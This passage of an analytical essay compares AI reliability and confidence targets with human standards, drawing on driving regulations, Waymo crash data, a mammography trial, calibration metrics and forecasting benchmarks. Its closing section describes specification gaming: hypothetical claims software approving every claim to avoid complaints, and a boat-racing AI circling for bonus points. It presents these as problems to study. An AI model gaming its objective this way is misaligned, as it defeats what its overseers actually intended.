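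Human assessors share some faults too, especially if they had the same training, but a mistaken belief about burst pipes is unlikely to affect all of them on the same morning. A faulty software update could affect every claim at once, so even if the software matched the human error rate, the insurer's worst day would be much worse. Lowering the average rate wouldn't fully solve this, since even rare errors can arrive together. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe addresses the problem more directly. The insurer could apply it by limiting how many claims one version of the software may decide before somebody checks a sample.

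People are also a poor standard for some jobs. A reactor's protection system must respond the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown, and US regulators set mandatory response times for the computers involved. A tired operator might react late, but that is no reason to relax these requirements.

The main argument for a human standard is that an absolute limit can keep out a system that is safer than the people it would replace. If the insurer's supplier cut the AI's severe errors to five per 10,000 claims, the software would make half as many as the assessors, who make ten. But the limit is one, so the insurer would have to reject it. At a million claims a year, the insurer would then have 1,000 severe errors a year instead of 500. The accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for high-stakes work would exclude the assessors too, since they are right only 92% of the time. The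 same problem arises with driverless cars, where the severe errors are deaths rather than unpaid claims.

The right target depends largely on what would happen if the insurer rejected the AI. If the assessors would carry on as before, their errors are the harm that the AI could prevent, so the insurer should have a good reason for demanding a lower error rate than theirs. If the AI would do something that nobody does now, such as cancelling policies automatically overnight, the insurer loses little by rejecting it and has no human record to compare it with. An absolute limit on the AI's error rate is then more sensible.

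## Human standards already in use for driving and medicine

People will keep driving cars and reading breast scans if regulators reject the AI, so human performance is a suitable standard for both jobs. Both fields have adopted human-calibrated reliability targets and have had to define "as good as a person" in a way testers can check.

### The competent and careful driver in law

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes itself on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. The regulation also defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than in a competently and carefully driven manual car. Unlike an ordinary human baseline,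 which measures how a sample of people drove, this standard describes how people ought to drive.

British law uses nearly the same words. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety in Great Britain. A car could meet one aim and not the other. If driverless cars replaced all human drivers and crashed 20% less per mile, but cheap rides increased traffic by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the government proposed ten draft principles and took comments until 9 September 2026.

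On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such cars must match or exceed a competent human driver. It lists China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among the rules' supporters. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but one of the two legal texts, UN Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027 because countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026).

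The new rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe enough to sell (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real driving, and manufacturers must keep reporting incidents after release (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The rules don't reduce the human standard to one number. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no method would count as better than another.

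This flexibility is sensible, since a driver's reaction time in an emergency is of little use in judging behaviour at a crowded junction. But a manufacturer that can choose its own model driver has a reason to choose a mediocre one. The strictness of the standard will depend on the officials who examine the safety cases.

### How to simulate a careful driver

UN Regulation No. 157 is much more specific. Its guidance offers two models of how a careful driver would react in three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes hard.

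Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another, travelling at 40 km/h, starts to move into the lane just ahead. The gap between them shrinks by about 5.6 metres every second. In the simpler model, the driver responds as follows:

- The driver ignores the other car until it is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
- Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 2.2 metres.
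- Starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds and 4.2 metres.
- The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity, and uses up 2.9 metres.
- Full braking then brings the two cars to the same speed within a further 0.7 metres.

The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when the other car leaves its normal path. If the gap is 12 metres, the collision is preventable and the automated system has to avoid it. If the gap is 8 metres, the collision is unpreventable by human standards, although under the regulation automated systems should avoid some of these collisions too. A system with the same brakes that needed only half a second before braking would need a gap of 6.4 metres.

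The other model describes a driver who anticipates trouble by checking whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross. This driver brakes gently at first, then harder if the gap keeps shrinking. In the same example, this driver would start braking when the cars were up to 42 metres apart, whereas the simpler model's driver sees no danger until they are two seconds from colliding, or about 11 metres apart. But the anticipating driver never brakes as hard as the simpler model's driver, so the two models can give different results for which collisions were preventable.

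The regulation's main text also contains a fixed rule for cut-ins. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

T > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and T is the seconds left before a collision when the other car's wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The formula contains no human performance data, so testers can check it on a track as they would an absolute target.

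### Careful drivers, average drivers and crash records

Real drivers are sometimes drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, but neither model driver ever is. A car can therefore be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than a careful one.

In a hypothetical city, careful drivers do 90% of the driving and crash once per million miles. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers do the other 10% and crash 11 times per million miles. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or two crashes per million miles. Police records include only 60% of crashes, so the recorded rate is 1.2 per million miles. A driverless car crashes 1.5 times per million miles, and its manufacturer reports every crash, however minor.

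| Standard | Crashes per million miles | The driverless car, at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 1.0 | 50% worse |
| Average driver | 2.0 | 25% better |
| Police records of all drivers | 1.2 | 25% worse |

The comparison in the last row is unfair because it counts all of the car's crashes but only some of the human ones. If the police would also have learned of 60% of the car's crashes, its comparable rate is 0.9, which is again 25% lower than the human rate.

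The choice between the other two standards depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether replacing all the city's drivers would reduce crashes should use the average crash rate. A careful driver deciding whether to ride in the car should use the careful driver's rate. The legal standards resemble the careful-driver standard, but crash databases don't record how carefully people drove on trips without a crash. Comparisons based on real crashes therefore generally use averages, which are easier to beat than the standard in the law.

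### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study led by Waymo's own safety researchers, covers 56.7 million miles of this driving through January 2025. The researchers calculated human crash rates for the same areas and similar roads and vehicles, using police reports and state mileage figures. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes they compared: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death.

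The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

| Outcome at intersections | Reduction compared with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found no type for which Waymo's rate was significantly higher.

IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, provides an outside check on Waymo's safety in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places over the same period. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The comparison is based on 64 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

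IIHS also faced the reporting problem from the invented city. Companies had reported 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged, but IIHS judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report and discarded the rest. If the same 22% applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the company would have reported about 290 in total. Comparing all of those with the 200 expected from police records would have made Waymo look 45% worse than people.

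A 68% reduction would satisfy even the careful drivers in the invented city, whose crash rate is half the average. Real careful drivers may crash even less often than that, but nobody has measured them well enough to say. The results also apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo operates. The peer-reviewed study covers about a fifth of the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026, according to the company's online dashboard.

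### How many miles without a death

These comparisons rely mostly on injuries and airbag deployments because deaths are rare. *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

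If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as people, the chance that they would travel n miles without a death would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be as low as 5%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. For injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives a required distance of only 3.9 million miles.

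Cars that really are safer would also often fail this test. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. Cars that were twice as safe would cause one and a half on average, with only a 22% chance of causing none. Even cars ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. One death doesn't prove that the cars are worse than people, but it increases the distance needed to 435 million miles, and a second increases it to 578 million. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, instead of just no worse, would take more than ten billion miles.

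Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's figure, but the company can't claim to have passed the test, because one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but RAND's human death rate includes crashes like this, so a fair comparison either counts them on both sides or leaves them out on both. The national rate is also only a rough standard for taxis that drive mainly in cities, and it changes over time. In 2024 it was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would reduce the distance needed to 250 million miles. The calculation also treats the cars as identical throughout, although their software changed many times.

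### Non-inferiority in breast screening

Crash researchers have to adjust for differences in where and when Waymo's taxis and human drivers travel. Medical researchers can often avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to a new method or the existing one. They then have to decide how much worse the new method may be before it counts as a failure.

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two methods are equally good. In a small screening trial with 5,000 women in each group, for example, each method might miss cancer in eight women. The difference would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would be so wide that the new method could be missing 2.7 times as many cancers as the old one. A non-inferiority trial therefore fixes a margin in advance, as the insurer did for its software. Here the margin is a limit on the ratio of the new method's rate of harm to the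 old one's, and the whole confidence interval for that ratio has to lie below it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a large Swedish trial of this kind. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group of 52,872, two radiologists read each scan, the standard practice. In the group of 53,043, AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the scan. MASAI therefore compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, and its results don't show how the AI would perform alone.

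The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some grow quickly after the scan, but others were visible and the readers missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates correspond to 82 and 93 women, and a ratio R of 0.88. The approximate 95% confidence interval is

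exp(ln R ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93))

or 0.65 to 1.18. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. But it makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely, and Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

The same data would pass with a margin of 20% but fail with one of 15%. Statistics can't determine which margin is right, because that depends on how much extra harm the other benefits would justify. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. In an earlier report from the trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, which could matter a lot where radiologists are scarce.

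Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that breast screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, counting interval cancers as missed. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are hard to read, the figures were 71.1% and 60%. With or without AI, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have shown up at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Following both groups through later screenings should help show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

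Non-inferiority testing has a further weakness for products that change often. If each new version is allowed to miss up to 20% more cancers than the last, four updates could double the rate of missed cancers even though every version passed its test. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. A hospital can prevent it by comparing every version with the original human standard.

### Whether slightly better than people is good enough

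A margin allows a system to be slightly worse than people, but driverless cars have prompted a dispute about how much better than people they should have to be.

Kalra and Groves (2017) of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They simulated hundreds of possible futures for American roads and compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in most of the futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

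The case for releasing driverless cars before they are much safer than people rests mainly on how early release affects later cars, which is much harder to predict than the number of lives saved at first. About 39,300 people died on American roads in 2024. By a simplified calculation, driverless cars that did a tenth of the driving would prevent about 390 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than people, and about 3,500 if they were 90% safer. Releasing the less safe cars ten years before the safer ones were ready would therefore save about 3,900 lives. That gain would disappear if a terrible crash in those years turned the public against the technology and kept the safer cars off the road for a little over a year. It would nearly double if the early driving taught developers enough to finish the safer cars a year sooner.

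Surveys suggest that the public wants driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Respondents would tolerate driverless cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and half wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than today's. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) also found very high demands for safety in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attributed these demands partly to a dislike of leaving decisions to algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average.

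Most drivers can be right to believe they are better than average. In the invented city they are, because a few dangerous drivers cause more than half of the crashes. A car that is 25% safer than average would increase a careful driver's own risk of crashing by 50%, so careful drivers are right to ask for a safer one. They would still benefit if drunk drivers took driverless taxis home. A city could therefore allow the cars early without pressing careful drivers to use them. People's survey answers may also differ from what they do when a cheap taxi is available.

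A stronger objection to releasing cars as soon as they beat the average is that an average can hide new kinds of error. RoSPA, a British safety charity, told the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers risk "masking important differences". In October 2023, for example, a driverless car from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Few human drivers would have moved the car without checking where she was. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, a fault that a low overall crash rate did not reveal.

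An average can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would injure 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by a fifth, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would rise by half.

Waymo's study partly answers this objection, because it reports each type of crash separately and found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Its finding of no significant increase in the rarest types is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that the imaginary trial of 10,000 women was. As in medicine, a regulator could set a non-inferiority margin for each kind of harm it cares about most, as well as a target for the total. The cars would need to travel several times RAND's 275 million miles to show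 that they meet a margin for pedestrian deaths alone, because these are only a fraction of all road deaths.

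## Calibrating an AI's confidence to the truth or to people

The standards for driving and breast screening compare how much harm people and machines do, but they don't specify how sure a machine should be of each decision. That confidence matters to anyone choosing which decisions to check. A developer can aim for ordinary calibration, where the system's confidence matches how often it is right, or for human-calibrated confidence, which matches how unsure or divided people are. The two aims agree when people's own confidence is accurate, but otherwise an AI that matches people will be miscalibrated.

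### Measuring confidence against the truth

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a system's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 60% to 70%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The insurer's AI reports 99% confidence in every decision, so all its answers fall in one bin. It is right 96% of the time, so its ECE is 0.03.

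Errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose a bin covering 80% to 100% confidence holds 50 decisions made at 80%, all of them right, and 50 made at 100%, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the AI's confidence was off by 20 percentage points in both groups.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of

(c − o)²

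where c is the stated confidence in an answer, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If answers given with confidence c are right with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The last term is the penalty for miscalibration, which disappears when c equals p.

Suppose the insurer's trainees say they are 80% sure of their decisions on complicated claims but get only 65% right. An equally accurate AI could report 80% confidence, as the trainees do, or 65%, which matches its accuracy. It might also be able to tell that it gets 75% of the simpler half of these claims right and 55% of the rest.

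| What the AI reports | ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every claim, like the trainees | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 65% on every claim | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 75% on the simpler half, 55% on the rest | 0 | 0.2175 |

Copying the trainees adds 0.0225 to the AI's Brier score, making it no better than if the AI had said 50% every time. The last two rows have the same ECE, but the Brier score also improves when the AI is less confident in riskier claims.

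Whether real people are this overconfident depends on the type of question. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite psychological research in which people showed little general overconfidence on questions with two options but were very overconfident when they had to give a range of numbers.

One argument for human-like confidence is that users may misread a model's wording. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* that a model might reasonably call itself "mostly certain" at 60%, while users might take the phrase to mean about 90%. But the model could avoid this misunderstanding by stating the number or choosing weaker words, without changing its confidence.

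### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still rate an admission of uncertainty below a fair answer that contains invented facts. When the researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a one in 365 chance of being right, so under right-or-wrong marking a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know".

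They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A system that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%.

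This would change the incentives for the insurer's AI, which loses accuracy if it refers its 50 least certain claims in 1,000 to a person. With a threshold of 75%, it scores 960 − 3 × 40 = 840 if it decides all 1,000 claims, and 935 − 3 × 15 = 890 if it refers those 50. The scheme still treats all wrong answers alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

Better marking can't remove every cause of miscalibration or error. The researchers reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning. They also show that good calibration doesn't stop a model from inventing facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

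### When people disagree

So far, every answer has been either right or wrong. If ten people judge the same item and split six to four, the best confidence for an AI to report depends on what would settle the question.

| AI's confidence in the majority's answer | Expected Brier score if a randomly chosen person's view settles it | If the majority's view settles it | If the facts show that the minority was right |
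|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

There may be no fact about whether an online comment is offensive beyond how readers react to it. If 60% of readers find a comment offensive, the next reader has about a 60% chance of doing so, and 60% is the best confidence for an AI to report. The same applies to a sentence with two reasonable readings. In these cases, an AI whose confidence matches the split among people is also calibrated to the truth, because the truth is how people respond.

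A burst pipe is different because a plumber can open the wall and find out how long it leaked, even if six assessors think the leak was sudden and four think it went on for months. If the wall shows months of damage, an AI that copied the split by giving a sudden leak a 60% chance has a squared error of 0.36. An AI that had learned to recognise the signs and gave it a 10% chance has a squared error of 0.01. One such claim is weak evidence against the 60% estimate, which allows for a 40% chance that the majority is wrong. But if the majority turned out to be right on only 30 of 100 claims with this split, copying it would give an average squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for reporting 30%. Training the AI to match the assessors would then reward it for repeating their mistake.

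The table's middle column corresponds to the usual way of measuring calibration, which counts the majority's answer as correct. Baan and colleagues applied this measure to a hypothetical model that reproduces human votes perfectly. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, for about 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The hypothetical model always favours the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is only 75%, because people are divided, so its ECE is 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it chose the majority's answer only 74% of the time.

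Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes on each item instead. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a model that assigns 90% and 10% to an item on which people split six to four is off by 0.3. They then applied a standard correction that softens all of RoBERTa's probabilities by the same factor. Its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction removed some of the worst mismatches but worsened the match on items that RoBERTa had matched almost perfectly.

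This is a convincing argument against treating a divided majority as the truth, but it doesn't show that the votes themselves are the truth. One item in the dataset asks whether a woman making a design on a loom is sewing. Thirty-five people answered that she definitely was, 34 that she definitely wasn't, and 31 that they couldn't tell. People weave on looms, so the 34 have the better case, and a model that matched the votes would reproduce the voters' confusion. The method also needs many votes per item, which most datasets lack.

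### Whether models are unsure where people are

Researchers have also checked whether models' uncertainty resembles people's without special training. They usually measure human disagreement by entropy, which for two options is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split, 0.97 for six to four and 1 for an even split. They then calculate the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and check whether it rises and falls with human disagreement.

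Moore and colleagues started with 38 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, which had collected over 500,000 responses to them. They tried eight measures of uncertainty on small Llama and Mistral models. The entropy of the model's ten most likely next words or word fragments matched the human responses best, though the match was weaker in larger models. They treat a correlation of 0.3 as meaningful, but with only 38 questions, a correlation of that size is barely distinguishable from zero.

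*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) reports a larger study, with 2,998 survey questions and ten models. Several entropy measures correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or higher in every model. But the models picked people's most popular answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance, and ranked the remaining answers almost at random. A model can therefore be about as unsure as people are while favouring an answer that few of them chose. Some of the correlation may come from the number of options, since more options tend to raise entropy for both people and models.

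*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest study, covers 30 models and adjusts human entropy for the number of options. The match between the models' uncertainty and people's was weak to moderate. It was strongest on 421 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge and very weak on 8,724 questions of opinion or preference. It almost vanished when models had to write their own answers. The result on opinion questions is a problem for human-calibrated targets, because those are the questions where matching people makes the most sense.

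Training models to follow instructions generally worsened both their match with people and their calibration on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal activations may still contain some of the information missing from their outputs. In Gemma 2 9B, a simple statistical model using the internal activations predicted human disagreement with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for the output probabilities.

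Moore and colleagues also conclude that the models were mostly better calibrated than people, whose calibration error was 0.21 to 0.23 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.445 on open ones. That comparison is unfair to people because the researchers calculated the human error question by question but grouped the models' answers into bins, where errors can cancel out. They also inferred people's confidence from disagreement and response times instead of asking for it. Because none of the 30 models has more than 13 billion parameters, the results may not apply to today's leading systems.

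*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight image-recognition models with human votes on two sets of pictures. One set has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 51 votes each. The other has 3,572 faces, for which up to ten people each named the emotion.

| | Animals and vehicles | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
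| Images on which people split but all eight models agreed | 5,044 (50.4%) | 1,195 (33.5%) |
| Of those, images that most models got wrong | 8 | 103 |

Singh and Pakrashi regard the images in the middle row as a critical failure, because people would ask for a second opinion and the models would not. This concern is reasonable for the faces, where the observers' opinions are nearly the only evidence, but much less persuasive for the photographs. With 51 voters, a single careless click counts as a split, and average disagreement in that set was low. The models' shared answer was wrong on only 0.16% of the disputed photographs, so near-certainty was close to the right level of confidence, and making the models as doubtful as people would have worsened their calibration.

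The study shows that agreement between models is a poor way to find ambiguous cases. All eight models agreed on 93% of the photographs on which people were unanimous, but also on 78% of those on which people were split. Singh and Pakrashi attribute this to training on a single label per image, which gives a model no sign that anyone disagreed.

### Training on human disagreement

Lu and colleagues gave language models that missing information. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on three tasks: detecting sarcasm, telling positive from negative emotion, and recognising offensive posts. Between three and six annotators had labelled each text. In the first stage, the models learned from examples that included a label, an explanation and a confidence score. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded them for good explanations and for confidence close to the annotators' split. If a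 model reports 90% confidence in a label that 60% of annotators chose, its confidence reward is 0.7 out of a possible 1.

The largest improvement was for Llama 3.1 on sarcasm.

| Training | Accuracy | Average gap from the annotators' split | Correlation with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 85.1% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Label, explanation and confidence | 83.3% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Full method | 85.6% | 0.13 | 0.76 |

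Most of the improvement in confidence came from including confidence in the training examples, and the rest of the method mainly recovered the lost accuracy. Little of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. When Lu and colleagues trained the other model, Qwen 3, on emotion and tested it on sarcasm, the average gap was 0.30, twice the gap after training on sarcasm. The targets are also imprecise. If three out of five annotators call a post offensive, the share of all readers who would agree could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

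Earlier studies had found that training on the full split of votes, known as a soft label, makes models more accurate than training on a single answer. But collecting more votes also corrects faulty labels, which could explain the improvement. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects. They showed 480 people handwritten digits and artificial, deliberately ambiguous ones, and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Each image received about six sets of answers. The researchers then trained three small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and soft labels.

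For the artificial digits, the new majority label differed from the original computer-generated label on about a third of images. On images that people agreed about, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and using soft labels added another 4 to 7. On disputed images, correcting the labels added only 1 to 4 points, and soft labels added 4 to 6. Soft labels also brought the networks' probabilities on disputed images much closer to the human votes. Soft labels therefore help beyond correcting the labels, at least for small networks that read digits.

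The researchers judged accuracy by what most people see, which is sensible for artificial digits because nobody wrote them. Handwritten digits can also be judged by what the writer meant, which their original labels record. About 3% of those labels changed when other people voted. Pavlovic and colleagues mention that most observers may see a 1 where somebody wrote a 7. A bank reading the amount on a cheque needs the 7, and software trained on the votes would repeat the majority's mistake.

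### AI and expert human forecasters

Forecasts by people and AI systems can be compared directly with the truth, because both give probabilities that can be scored once the outcomes are known. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

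The gap has since narrowed on ForecastBench, a continuing test that draws questions from prediction markets and from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. The institute's later analysis, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, finds that the best systems have probably caught up but not pulled ahead. A test of an entry from the company Cassi AI found no significant difference in accuracy from superforecasters (p = 0.41), but establishing parity would require a non-inferiority test.

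Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in superforecasters, disputes that AI has caught up with them. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. It adds that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one remained above it in April, after more questions had resolved.

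The firm also surveyed superforecasters, who object in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer. They add that on many questions about weather, sport and finance, access to data helps more than judgement, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. These criticisms are fair whoever makes them, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

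*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, doubts that any of them shows a bot to be equivalent to a superforecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters, and expects the AI systems to match the forecasters in about six months.

An AI can equal the superforecasters' Brier score without giving the same probabilities, so even a firm finding of parity would show only that it had met a human-level target, not a human-calibrated one. Copying human probabilities can still be a good strategy. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, compares 527 entries with a forecaster who repeats the market price. The price is in effect a crowd's estimate of the probability, and 442 of the entries scored significantly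 worse. The superforecasters' median beat the price by 0.017 Brier points and Cassi AI's entry from May 2026 beat it by 0.022, although neither lead is significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. Most of these AI systems would therefore have improved their scores by copying people, whereas the insurer's AI made its score worse by copying the trainees. Before choosing a human-calibrated target for questions of fact, a developer should check how accurate the people's confidence is.

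## Keeping an AI's behaviour close to what people do

Copying the trainees' confidence made the insurer's AI less well calibrated, but copying people's behaviour can make an AI easier to manage. The insurer has seen most of what assessors do, including most of their mistakes, and knows how to deal with it. A developer can therefore treat the range of human behaviour as a safety limit, so that an AI rarely does anything a person in its place would not do. This limit restricts which actions a system takes, not how often it errs or how sure it is, so it isn't a human-calibrated target in either the reliability or the confidence sense.

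### How hard optimisation leads to extreme actions

Suppose the insurer scores its claims staff on how many claims they close in a day, minus a penalty for each complaint. This works fairly well for people, who raise their scores by working faster or explaining their decisions better. Software that searched every possible way of raising the score might approve all claims in full within a second, since customers who get everything they ask for don't complain. The insurer never thought to forbid this because no assessor would do it.

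*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives real examples of the same problem. An AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit one bonus and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. In both cases, the score matched what the designers wanted for ordinary behaviour but not for extreme behaviour.

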